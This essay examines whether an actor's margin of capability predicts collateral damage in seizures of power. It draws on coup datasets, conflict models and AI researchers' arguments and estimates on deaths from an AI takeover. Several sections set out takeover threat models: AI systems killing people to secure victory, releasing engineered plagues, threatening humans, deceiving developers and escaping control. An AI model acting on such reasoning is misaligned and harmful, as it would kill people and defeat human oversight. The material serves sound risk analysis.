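# Does the capability of an actor seizing power predict how much collateral damage occurs?

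## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A seizure of power is an attempt to take control of a state, or of something larger, by force, threat or deception. It starts with the first open move and ends when one side has won. Some seizures end within hours and kill nobody, while others become wars that last for years, in which many of those killed had no part in the dispute. Political scientists have long studied such struggles among soldiers, rebels and governments. More recently, some researchers have come to fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power over human affairs.

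The claim is that an actor who can only just take power will do more harm to bystanders than one with overwhelming superiority, because the weaker actor has to fight for longer, use cruder means and fear its opponents more. Versions of it appear in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and in a comment by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* Both present it as a judgement from general reasoning, not as a finding.

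If the claim is true, harm peaks when an actor is only just capable of winning, and falls as capability increases beyond that point. This would contradict an assumption behind some arguments about AI safety. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne 2024) uses the example of a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk on her hands lets her climb higher first, so it makes the fall worse. Similarly, if an AI safety failure is certain, and if a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, then a measure that delays the failure until the system is more powerful makes things worse. If the claim is true, the second condition would be false over part of the range. A delay that took a system from barely able to win to far beyond resistance would make its victory less bloody. The two views do not flatly contradict each other, because *AI Safety* considers any safety failure, while the claim covers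 only seizures that succeed.

### Capability and margin

Capability means what an actor can do to take power and keep it. It includes force, meaning troops and weapons, or whatever would serve the same purpose for an AI system. Position is the role the actor already has, such as command of the palace guard. Information is what the actor knows about its opponents and what it can keep them from knowing. Capability also includes the ability to make other people expect the actor to win.

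Margin is how far the capability of the actor seizing power exceeds that of the people resisting it. A barely capable actor has a small margin, so it can win but has a real chance of failing. A decisively superior actor has a margin so wide that resistance cannot change the outcome. Because margin depends on both sides, the same group of officers can be barely capable against one government and decisively superior against another.

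An actor can have some parts of capability and lack others. According to DW's *Coup failure*, the coup plotters in Turkey in 2016 took the army's headquarters, the state broadcaster and the main transport choke points in Istanbul and Ankara, and they had a huge advantage in firepower over scattered loyalist forces. But the team they sent to capture President Erdoğan missed him by minutes, their attack on the presidential palace stalled, and the coup failed.

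The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup had much more power than the loyalists around Boris Yeltsin (reviewed in Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). But Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were decrepit old generals whose men were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt their own troops and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

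Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. He contrasts this with a battle, which the stronger side wins, and an election, which the more popular side wins. An officer who dislikes the plotters may join them anyway if he thinks everyone else is about to. Orbach accepts the general idea but doubts that it explains as much as Singh thinks. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. And the Turkish plotters broadcast to the nation from a captured station, much as Singh would have advised, but Erdoğan still reached the public through an aide's phone.

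For an AI system, the nearest thing to position is the combination of its deployment context (where and for what purpose people use it), its affordances (the resources and openings it has there) and its permissions (what its operators authorise it to do). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these three factors. A mediocre system with wide permissions could be better placed to seize something than a brilliant one with none.

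The claim that "weaker actors do more harm" is therefore ambiguous, because an actor can lack force or lack power over what people expect. The most harmful actor may be one with plenty of force but little power over expectations, since it can kill many people but cannot get them to stand aside. A researcher who counted only troops and weapons would classify that actor as strong.

### Collateral damage and the three stages of harm

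Collateral damage means deaths and other serious harm to people who are not the seizer's direct opponents. Data on coups rarely match this definition. The *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2019) counts everyone who dies during a coup or as a direct result of it, including ousted leaders and plotters who face execution, so its totals don't separate palace guards from bystanders. Civil war researchers use a closer measure, one-sided violence, which is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or organised armed group. They count it separately from battle deaths, but it excludes civilians who die in crossfire or from hunger.

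Harm can come at three stages: during the seizure itself, during consolidation, or during the later use of power, once nobody can take that power back. Consolidation is the period after a successful seizure in which the new holder removes or wins over those who could still reverse it. The reasons Redwood Research gives for deaths in an AI takeover fit this division fairly well. Killing large numbers of people might make the seizure more likely to succeed, and it might help the AI systems hold on to power during consolidation. Later, people might die because industrial expansion destroys what they need to survive, or because the AI systems have some preference about humans that involves killing or drastically altering them.

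The reasoning behind the claim applies mainly to seizure and consolidation. A small margin makes the fight longer and gives the new ruler more reason to fear its rivals, who might narrowly win next time. It is much less clear why margin should matter once power is secure. By then the holder's aims seem to matter more than how narrowly it won, and a very capable holder can do more of whatever it wants, good or bad. If most of the harm comes at that late stage, the claim could be right about the fighting even though margin has little effect on total harm.

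### Harm given success and harm per attempt

The claim is about harm given success, which is the expected harm among only those attempts where the seizer wins. Harm per attempt is the expected harm across all attempts, including failed ones. It is easy to mistake a claim about harm given success for one about weak actors in general.

Suppose two people have locked themselves out of their houses. One calls a locksmith, who drills out the lock and gets in every time, doing $100 of damage. The other uses a crowbar, which gets him in one time in ten and does $500 of damage when it works. The other nine times, he gives up without doing any damage. The crowbar does five times as much damage as the drill when the door opens, but only half as much per try on average, $50 against $100. If each failed try with the crowbar also did $100 of damage, its average would rise to $140 per try, and it would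 do more damage than the drill by either measure.

Anyone who assumes a seizure will succeed needs to know the harm given success. Anyone deciding how much to worry about barely capable actors needs to know the harm per attempt, which depends on how often they fail and how much harm their failures do. Failed attempts can be violent. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes how soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for several hours across Niger's capital, Niamey, on 29 August 2026, before the defence ministry announced that the government had regained control. Redwood Research expects that failed attempts on the way to an AI takeover could kill many people.

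### What counts as a coup

Much of the evidence on human seizures of power comes from coups, and a good deal of that evidence relies on a list in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They count a coup attempt when soldiers or other elites inside the state try, illegally and overtly, to unseat the sitting chief executive. "Illegally" excludes ordinary political pressure, such as when a Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. "Overtly" excludes plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent as an excuse for repression. An attempt counts even if nobody dies, and most coups are bloodless. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters of 1991 deposed Gorbachev for three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Under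 this definition, there were 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

In a rebellion, an armed group outside the state fights the state's forces, as the Taliban did before they took Kabul in 1996. A revolution needs mass participation, as in Bolivia's popular uprising of 1952. In a foreign-imposed regime change, the ruler is removed mainly by another country's army, as when Tanzania drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979. Foreign help does not by itself exclude a case from Powell and Thyne's list. They include the Iranian coup of 1953 because Iranians carried it out, though they think it would have been unlikely without CIA influence. They exclude self-coups, in which a sitting ruler takes powers that the constitution does not give him.

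These distinctions are hard to apply in practice. When Powell and Thyne checked the doubtful entries in fourteen earlier lists, they found that 153 supposed coups were insurgent fighting and another 167 involved no open challenge to the executive. Some events are borderline under any definition. Koehler and Albrecht, in *Revolutions and the Military*, study "endgame coups", in which the military leadership steps in after a mass uprising to preserve the regime's authoritarian machinery. Marshall and Marshall classify the fall of Burkina Faso's president in 2014 as a resignation, although the army's chief of staff had announced a transitional government before the president stepped down.

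The total number of coups depends on the rules for counting them. Marshall and Marshall require a month in power for success, not a week. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, which includes conspiracies, listed 1,161 events as of February 2026. Individual lists also change. Powell and Thyne, who still update theirs, added the Niger attempt on the day it happened and warned of substantial revisions to come.

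When measuring harm, seven days is an acceptable cutoff for most seizures of power. A purge in the third week is part of consolidation, and a researcher who counts only deaths around the date of the coup will miss it.

### The ideal test and its substitutes

An ideal test would compare several hundred attempts to seize power from the same government, by actors with the same aims but randomly assigned strength, from hopeless to irresistible. A researcher would record bystander deaths at each stage of every attempt, including the failures. If the claim is right, then among successful attempts, deaths should fall and the fighting should get shorter as the actor's margin of strength over the government widens. To show that deaths peak at some intermediate strength, the researcher would also need the attempts that were too weak to win, because deaths must be lower on both sides of a peak.

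Researchers can't assign strength at random, and actors choose when to strike, so the cases we observe are not a fair sample. This distortion is called a selection effect. In the formal model in Little's *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (2017), officers want to join a coup only if others join. Once a regime has survived an attempt, they know it is relatively strong and may hold back however much they come to dislike it. Some plotters get quite far before holding back. Orbach describes a society of mid-ranking Japanese officers in the early 1930s who planned to massacre the country's political leadership with naval bombers and poison gas, then gave up when it became clear that most of the military was against them. A list of overt attempts would omit this weak group and its extremely bloody plan. The weak actors who do strike may be unusually desperate, or may have had good reason to think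 they were stronger than they looked.

Margin is also hard to see in advance. Judging it afterwards by who won makes capability another name for success, and the Soviet plotters are a warning against doing so. Older records don't help much. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *Varieties of Coups D'état*, found no global dataset with adequate information on who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime, so they built one called Colpus. There are no cases of AI takeover. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, calls superhuman AI unprecedented "in a real sense", which is why forecasters fall back on reference classes, groups of past events that resemble it in some respect.

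Only partial substitutes for the ideal test are available. Mathematical models of conflict can vary margin and hold everything else fixed, as the ideal test would, but their results depend on their assumptions being right. Studies of bloodshed in coups can use the leaders' rank as a rough measure of capability. They compare elite-officer coups, led by officers inside the political elite, with combat-officer coups, led by officers outside it, mostly of middle and lower rank. Singh found that coups succeed more often when their leaders rank higher, which is some reason to trust that measure. But captains and generals may also want different things, so a difference in bloodshed may not be due to capability.

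Comparisons of repression after successful and failed coups provide evidence about consolidation, but they show only who won, not by how much. Research on one-sided violence by rebels and governments covers many more deaths, often in wars where the rebels are not close to taking the capital. Case histories can show whether a particular ruler killed out of fear, which no dataset records, but they cover very few cases. Experiments and incidents with AI systems involve the right kind of actor, but so far their stakes have been far smaller than control of a state.

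## Arguments and estimates from AI researchers

AI researchers have offered several reasons why a barely capable AI system might do more harm than a decisively superior one. Most of the discussion is in blog posts and their comments, and the people who give numbers generally call them guesses. Some of the reasons imply that a stronger system would leave more people alive, while another implies only that it would kill people faster.

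### Why a barely capable system might kill more people

Christiano gave his reasons in 2023, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He guessed that an AI system in full control would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, mostly because it could expand its industry about a month sooner if it didn't have to keep the Earth habitable. He thought a very powerful system could also guard against human resistance using negligible resources, but a weak one might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or might have no way to make sure people were harmless except by killing them.

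Threats matter most during the seizure. A decisively superior system could make the same threats as a weaker one, but people would have more reason to believe them and give in, so it would probably carry out fewer. The actor's fear of the survivors lasts longer, continuing while it consolidates power.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger fraction of people, because he thinks they would find it harder to secure "a very high chance of takeover" without doing so. On this account, a system with a 70% chance of winning might kill millions of people to raise that chance to 95%, whereas a system that starts at 99.9% could improve its chance very little by killing.

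A reader commenting on the Redwood Research notes argued that an AI system only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would face threats from missiles, sabotage and people building a rival AI. If it had enough robots to keep its industry running, the reader wrote, it could remove all of these dangers at once by releasing an engineered virus.

Greenblatt replied that killing might not help much. He pointed to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which AI systems gradually gain control. By the end, killing people would make almost no difference to the systems' prospects, and doing so earlier would have risked a stronger human response. He also asked about the "marginal returns to death", such as whether killing 90% of people improves the odds of takeover more than killing 30%. If killing 30% is enough to break organised resistance, even a system that treats humans as a threat has no strategic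 reason to kill more. Killing fewer people may also let a system keep some human allies while it still needs them.

A weak system may also need people to keep it running. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, points out that an AI system gains nothing from destroying civilisation if it runs on electricity from power plants that only humans can operate. So a barely capable system could be both more threatened by people and more dependent on them than a more capable one. The threat would tend to raise the death toll, and the dependence would tend to lower it.

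Whether an AI system's fear of people outweighs its dependence on them depends on its weaknesses. In Sotala's main example, the system is better at biological attack than humanity is at biological defence, but only moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses drone factories it has bought legally to take over abandoned facilities. This system has reason to fear people but little need of them, which is probably the most lethal combination. Sotala adds that a system expecting humans to destroy it might attack even if it isn't sure it could rebuild.

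### The argument about suffering

In March 2026, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong argued that if a misaligned AI system will eventually defeat humanity, it will cause more suffering the less capable it is when it turns against people. The argument is partly that a weaker system would have to fight a longer and cruder war, whereas one with something like molecular nanotechnology might win in hours or days, before most people understood what was happening.

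The contributor puts more weight on what a weak system would need people for. Humans farm animals because they can't yet make meat and leather from scratch as cheaply. Similarly, an AI system that couldn't build everything it wanted might keep people as labourers or use them to model human behaviour. It might also have picked up a distorted preference about human-like things during training, which the contributor compares to people breeding dogs into shapes that cause them chronic pain. A stronger system could satisfy the same preference with artificial substitutes instead of actual humans.

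Christiano and the LessWrong contributor both say that weaker systems do more harm, but Christiano thinks a very powerful system would have little practical reason to kill people, while the contributor expects it to kill everyone quickly. That is the most harm possible if harm is measured in deaths, so the contributor's argument doesn't support the idea that a wide margin saves lives.

An AI system that needs people to run its power plants has a reason not to kill them, but also a reason to keep them working under terrible conditions. A weak system might therefore cause fewer deaths but more suffering than a strong one that doesn't need human labor.

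I doubt that would be the contributor's weakest point, though, because there is a problem with timing.

A system that seizes power while it is still weak will probably keep improving, and it will stop needing human labour once it can build enough robots. The suffering caused by using people for labour might then last only a few years. Artificial workers could also suffer if they are sentient, and a strong system could make far more of them than there are humans.

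*Why alignment risk might peak before ASI* also puts the greatest danger at middling capability, but for a different reason. Humans control the hardware and electricity that AI systems run on, so a system that tries to make its surroundings predictable would try to control humans until it no longer depended on them. This argument concerns how likely a system is to seek control, not how many people would be harmed if it did.

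### How much of the death toll could depend on margin

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research contain the most detailed estimate of deaths. He guesses that if misaligned AI systems take over, about 50% of people alive at the time will die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He counts some things as death that others might not, such as altering someone so drastically without their consent that they become a very different person.

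He divides the deaths among three causes:

- **Industrial expansion.** This could go as far as boiling the oceans. Greenblatt gives it a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance of extinction. In expectation it kills about 30% of people.
- **An active wish to kill.** He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.
- **The takeover itself.** This includes consolidation and failed attempts along the way. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance of extinction.

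Margin bears most directly on the takeover itself. It may look as if this accounts for half of the total, since 25 is half of 50. But some of the people who survived a gentler takeover would die later from industrial expansion. Suppose for simplicity that the three causes are independent, and that they kill fractions *T* (takeover), *E* (expansion) and *W* (an active wish to kill). The fraction of people who die is then

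1 − (1 − *T*)(1 − *E*)(1 − *W*).

Greenblatt's figures give *T* = 0.25 and *E* = 0.30. He gives no expected value for *W*, but 0.06 is a reasonable reading of his 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction. The expected death toll is then 51% of humanity, close to his own estimate. If the takeover killed nobody, the toll would still be 34%. That would save about 17% of humanity, a third of the expected toll.

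Other people's estimates give margin a smaller role, mainly because they expect more deaths from industrial expansion. Greenblatt's estimate for expansion depends on his view that sparing people would probably delay it by less than a month, so even a very slight wish to keep people alive could be enough. He thinks there is an 85% chance that AI systems would have such a wish, or that someone else would give them a reason to act as if they did. One reader put the chance that they would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt later raised his estimates for expansion to a 35% chance that most people die and a 25% chance of something like extinction, in the discussion below the Redwood Research notes.

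The table uses the same formula for all three views. The expected deaths in the second and third rows are rough conversions from the probabilities just given, and the third row assumes that expansion kills everyone if the AI systems don't care.

| Source of the estimate for expansion | Deaths from expansion | Total if takeover kills nobody | Total if takeover kills 25% | Total if takeover kills 75% |
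|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's original notes | 30% | 34% | 51% | 84% |
| Greenblatt's later comment | 39% | 43% | 57% | 86% |
| Reader who doubts that AI systems would care | 88% | 88% | 91% | 97% |

On Greenblatt's view, margin could matter a great deal. He thinks the takeover itself might kill almost nobody or a majority of people, and on his original figures that could move the total death toll from about a third of humanity to well over three quarters. The sceptical reader expects nearly everyone to die afterwards anyway, so margin would hardly matter. They disagree mainly about what AI systems would want, and that largely determines whether the effect of capability is worth worrying about.

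Another LessWrong writer responded to Greenblatt, estimating that an AI takeover would kill 89% of people in expectation. The writer thinks intermediate death tolls are unlikely because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and either they would win or the AI system would exterminate them to end the threat. The writer compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

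The writer gives a 29% chance of extinction or something close to it, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. One can get the 89% from these numbers by leaving out the last group and assuming that half of the people die in the middle one. But that treats every outcome with few deaths as a case where no takeover happened, so it excludes the nearly bloodless takeover that the claim predicts for a decisively superior system.

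One reader thought an AI system might start a nuclear war that killed most people, then rebuild with robots. Greenblatt answered that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. The reader accepted that the higher figure was probably out of date.

An AI system's margin over rival AI systems could also affect how many people die from its expansion. Greenblatt and Christiano both worry about AI systems racing each other. Expanding a few days faster gains almost nothing for AI systems as a whole, but it could win one of them a much larger share of the resources. Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. An AI system could be decisively superior to humans but only slightly ahead of its AI rivals, so a wide margin over humanity would not be enough to keep humans safe.

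### What a decisively superior system might do

Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that they disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI system to gain an advantage that would make such fights short. Soares could still accept that a barely capable system would be especially destructive, but think that AI systems will pass through that stage too quickly for it to matter.

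But he doesn't think a short conflict would save anyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI system truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all life that originated on Earth. One of his reasons is that taking people apart for materials sounds easier than watching them closely enough to stop them building a competing superintelligence. One reply was that several superintelligent guards per person would still use far less than a trillionth of the system's resources.

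If that reply is right, guarding people takes a smaller share of the system's resources as its margin grows. But a completely indifferent system would have no reason to devote even a trillionth of them to it. Christiano similarly said that once the share is this small, tiny preferences decide the outcome. A wide margin removes fear as a reason for killing, but a decisively superior system could still leave everyone alive or kill everyone. That would depend on its aims, so we couldn't predict which from its capability alone.

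In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines a powerful system that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, so the system can trade for it or steal it. It gains most from stealing without being punished, less from trading, and least from stealing and being punished. It therefore trades if humans can credibly threaten to punish theft.

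Thompson then considers a stronger system. If humans can't punish it but can flee to a rival system, it limits what it takes so that they don't leave. If they can't flee, a patient system still leaves them enough to keep producing, so that it can take more later. Even a system with no long-term stake in humanity might have to pay in advance, since it can't steal what people haven't made yet. The worst outcome requires a short-sighted system that humans can neither punish nor escape.

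Thompson is more optimistic than Soares, but his model doesn't support the claim. In his sequence of cases, people do worse as their position weakens, while the claim predicts the opposite. Thompson mostly describes how much a secure ruler takes, while Christiano and Greenblatt describe killing during a struggle, so all three could be right about different stages. Thompson's result also requires humans to produce something useful to the system. In Greenblatt's industrial expansion, machines might produce everything, leaving people with nothing to withhold.

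### Values, capability and timing

Sotala argues that an AI system's values determine how intelligent it needs to be to get a useful advantage, which complicates any comparison between weak and strong systems. A system that mainly wants to calculate the digits of pi might be willing to destroy civilisation to remove a possible threat. One that wants currently living people to be happy would have to find a gentler way to take over, which might require more sophisticated abilities.

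A selection effect can make less capable systems look more destructive. Suppose two AI systems become more capable at the same rate, but only one cares about people. The indifferent system can attack as soon as it is able to win by releasing a plague, while the caring one has to wait until it can win without one. The indifferent system would therefore be less capable at the time of its takeover and would kill more people. But the difference in deaths would come from the systems' values, and making the indifferent system more capable before it attacked might not have saved anybody.

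Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination, from a major strategic advantage, enough to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned systems that aren't yet enormously capable. Each system attacks despite poor odds because another might otherwise get ahead of it. Humans eventually contain them all, but only after the attacks cause catastrophic damage.

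Those deaths would count towards harm per attempt but not towards harm given success, because none of the systems takes over. A system too weak to take over could still do more damage than a stronger one that succeeds with little collateral damage, so the death toll need not peak at the capability level where takeover first becomes possible.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why more capable systems are more likely to cause trouble. They are more likely to deceive their developers without anyone noticing, people give them more autonomy because they are more useful, and they have a better chance of escaping control and taking power.

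The same piece gives rough estimates of the risk if a developer makes no special effort to reduce it. For AI systems that triple the pace of AI research and development, the risk is as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The equivalent chance is around 5% for systems that speed up this work tenfold and around 25% for systems just able to automate it fully.

If we treat the figures as actual chances of takeover, this increase would outweigh even the largest reduction in deaths from a wider margin. This is a simplification, because the figures include lesser harms. If a takeover at the 5% level would kill everyone and one at the 25% level would kill 34% of people, the lowest total on Greenblatt's original figures, expected deaths would still rise from 5% of humanity to 8.5%. This could reverse at higher levels of capability if the chance of takeover stopped rising while takeovers kept becoming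 less deadly.

### Whether to delay failure

The LessWrong contributor concluded that even if attempts to align AI are likely to fail, it is worth delaying the failure until systems are more capable, because the resulting takeover will involve less suffering. The contributor presented this as an additional reason for delay, besides the usual one that it gives researchers time to solve the problem.

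The contributor also raised what seemed the strongest objection, that a weak system's failed takeover may warn people and lead them to prevent later attempts. The reply was that one argument applies if the AI system wins and the other if people stop it. That is true, but anyone deciding whether to delay has to choose before knowing which case will occur, so they need to weigh both.

In an example with invented numbers, an early attempt by a weak system to seize power has a 10% chance of success. It causes 100 units of suffering if it succeeds and 5 if it fails. A later attempt by a stronger system has a 90% chance of success, and causes 60 units if it succeeds and none if it fails. If the early attempt fails, there is a 50% chance that people heed the warning and prevent the later one.

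If the early attempt goes ahead, the expected suffering is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 60), or about 39 units. If it is delayed, the figure is 0.9 × 60, or 54 units. Delay is worse, even though the later victory causes much less suffering than the early one. Delay is better only if people would heed the warning less than about 19% of the time.

Extra research time can change this. If delay gave researchers a 50% chance of preventing the later attempt, the expected suffering with delay would fall to 27 units. Delay would still be better if a successful later attempt caused 100 units of suffering, as an early one would, because the expected suffering would be 45 units with delay and about 55 without it. In this example, delay is better mainly for the usual reason, that it gives researchers time to prevent a takeover, and the lower suffering from a later takeover adds little.

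So the advice depends heavily on whether people would respond to a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that they would in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They think even a large and fairly clear warning might bring a minimal response, or one that backfires, and they compare this to the handling of COVID. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* uses the same example, noting that COVID caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet society has not bought the protection against future pandemics that it could have.

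People may not agree that a warning has occurred. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who says that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so one person can see a warning where another sees a minor bug. This suggests that the clearest warnings would also be the most harmful, because they would be the ones that killed many people.

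*Warning shots*, however, reports that concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026 without a catastrophe from a failed AI takeover, and suggests that job losses could create the political will to act. If so, failed takeover attempts are less valuable as warnings, because people might act without them. That would weaken the objection to delay, but it would also make alignment less likely to fail.

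### What these arguments can establish without data

Arguments like these can show, without data, that a conclusion doesn't follow. Even if weak systems have more reason to fear people, strong systems aren't necessarily safe, because they may kill for other reasons. And even if stronger systems do less harm when they succeed in seizing power, it doesn't follow that we should prefer to face one.

They are much worse at producing numbers. Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, and one reader of the Redwood Research discussion complained of never knowing how seriously to take the percentages. People who had read the same arguments put the chance that AI systems would care about humans at anywhere from about 10% to 85%. The calculations above show what each set of guesses implies, but they don't make the guesses more reliable.

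In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) estimated risks from AI using comparisons such as the impact of human intelligence and of corporations. The average estimates ranged from about 0.03% to 4% for AI causing human extinction by 2070, and from about 16% to 26% for AI gaining control over current human resources. Dividing the highest extinction figure by the lowest control figure gives 25%, which matches Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction given takeover, and any other pairing gives less. The division is crude, since AI could gain control without a violent takeover, but it suggests that Greenblatt's figure is towards the high end of what these comparisons support.

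Some of the premises can be tested better against historical records. Greenblatt's claim about weaker systems assumes that mass killing makes a narrow victory more secure, and Christiano's claim assumes that a winner who can't control the survivors will kill them. Human plotters, rebels and new rulers have faced both situations many times.

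## Mathematical models of unequal contests and of the decision to strike

Mathematical models can show which assumptions the claim needs. The simplest describe a fight already under way, while others cover why the two sides fight and when an actor should strike.

### Lanchester's model of a battle

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle with a pair of equations. Suppose *A* attackers face *D* defenders of equal quality, everyone can see and aim at the enemy, and each soldier puts *k* enemies out of action per day. Then

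d*A*/d*t* = −*kD* and d*D*/d*t* = −*kA*.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *A* d*A* = *D* d*D*, so *A*² − *D*² stays the same throughout the battle, which is Lanchester's square law. A force twice as large fires twice as many shots, and each of its members faces half as much fire, so its strength grows with the square of its size.

Suppose 1,000 defenders fight to the end against 1,100 attackers. The difference in squares is 1,100² − 1,000² = 210,000, so √210,000, or about 458, attackers remain when the last defender falls. The attackers have lost 642, and the two sides together have lost 1,642. If there are 3,000 attackers instead, the same calculation gives 2,828 survivors and total losses of 1,172.

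Solving the equations for time shows that attackers who start with *A*₀ soldiers against *D*₀ defenders need

*t* = (1/2*k*) ln[(*A*₀ + *D*₀)/(*A*₀ − *D*₀)]

days to win. The table assumes that each soldier puts one enemy out of action every ten days, and it includes two attacks that fail.

| Attackers | Winner | Length of battle | Total losses on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Defenders | 3.1 days | 346 |
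| 900 | Defenders | 14.7 days | 1,464 |
| 1,100 | Attackers | 15.2 days | 1,642 |
| 3,000 | Attackers | 3.5 days | 1,172 |
| 10,000 | Attackers | 1.0 days | 1,050 |

Both columns of results peak near parity, as they must if the claim is true. But the battle against 1,100 attackers lasts about 4.4 times as long as the one against 3,000, while total losses are only 1.4 times as high. If bystanders die mainly because they can't get food or reach a hospital, their deaths depend on how long the battle lasts, so the narrow victory is much worse for them. If they die mainly from stray bullets, their deaths depend on the number of shots. Every shot in this model has the same chance of hitting a soldier, so shots rise in proportion to losses and the narrow victory is only 1.4 times as bad.

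The margin has such a small effect on losses because all 1,000 defenders die whenever the attackers win, so total losses in a victory are between 1,000 and 2,000. If the defenders instead surrender once a tenth of them have fallen, total losses are 190 against 1,100 attackers and 132 against 3,000, again a ratio of about 1.4. But if they surrender that soon only against 3,000 attackers, and fight to the end against 1,100, total losses are twelve times as high in the narrow victory. A wide margin therefore saves far more lives when it leads defenders to surrender than when it only lets the attackers win faster.

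The assumption of aimed fire may also be wrong. Shelling a district where the enemy is hiding probably kills more bystanders than rifle fire does, and a variant of the model covers shelling. In that variant, each side's losses depend on how many of its soldiers are in the area as well as how many enemy guns are firing, so both sides lose soldiers at the same rate whatever their sizes. If the defenders give up when 100 of them remain, the two sides lose 1,800 soldiers between them whether 1,100 or 3,000 attacked. With the smaller attacking force, the exchange lasts longer and the two sides fire about 1.5 times as many shells in total.

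### How hard each side tries

Soldiers in Lanchester's model always fight as hard as they can. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced a contest model in 1980 in which each side instead chooses how much effort to put into winning a prize of value *V*. If the seizer's effort is *x* and the defender's is *y*, the seizer wins with probability *ax*/(*ax* + *y*), where *a* is the seizer's relative effectiveness. If *a* is 3, one unit of the seizer's effort counts as much as three of the defender's.

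Each side keeps adding effort until another unit costs more than it adds to the expected prize. For the seizer, that point comes when *ayV*/(*ax* + *y*)² = 1. For the defender, it comes when *axV*/(*ax* + *y*)² = 1. Both can hold only if *x* = *y*, so the two sides spend the same amount, *Va*/(1 + *a*)², and total effort is

2*Va*/(1 + *a*)².

At *a* = 1, the sides are equal and total effort is 0.5*V*. At *a* = 3, the seizer wins 75% of the time and total effort falls to 0.375*V*. At *a* = 10, the seizer wins about 91% of the time and total effort falls to 0.165*V*.

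Effort peaks when the two sides are evenly matched, because a little more effort then changes the odds most. A badly outmatched defender gains almost nothing by trying harder, so it makes little effort, and the seizer can win without much effort either. The same happens when the seizer is weaker. At *a* = 1/3, total effort is again 0.375*V*, although the seizer now loses three times in four.

Effort is a reasonable proxy for harm when both sides use the same kind of weapon, but a poor one when methods differ. Bribes and broadcasts count as effort but hurt hardly anyone, while an engineered virus might take little effort to release and kill billions. Total effort at *a* = 10 is about a third of what it is at parity, so if each unit of effort does slightly more than three times as much damage to bystanders, total damage is as high as at parity.

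The model also assumes that both sides want the prize equally. Suppose that the seizer is ten times as effective, but the defenders value winning at 10*V* because they expect to die if they lose. Under the same equations, the seizer then spends 0.25*V* and the defenders spend 2.5*V*. The contest is even, and total effort is 2.75*V*, more than sixteen times what it was when the stakes were equal. So an actor that looks far more capable can still face fierce resistance if the defenders think that losing means death.

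### Why the two sides fight at all

Most disputes over power end without a battle. The usual starting point for explaining the exceptions is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon's puzzle is why the two sides ever fight, since war destroys things they both want and there should be some deal they both prefer to fighting.

In Fearon's example, two sides have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let *p* be side A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be each side's costs of war as a share of the prize. Both sides prefer a deal to war if it gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this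 interval the bargaining range.

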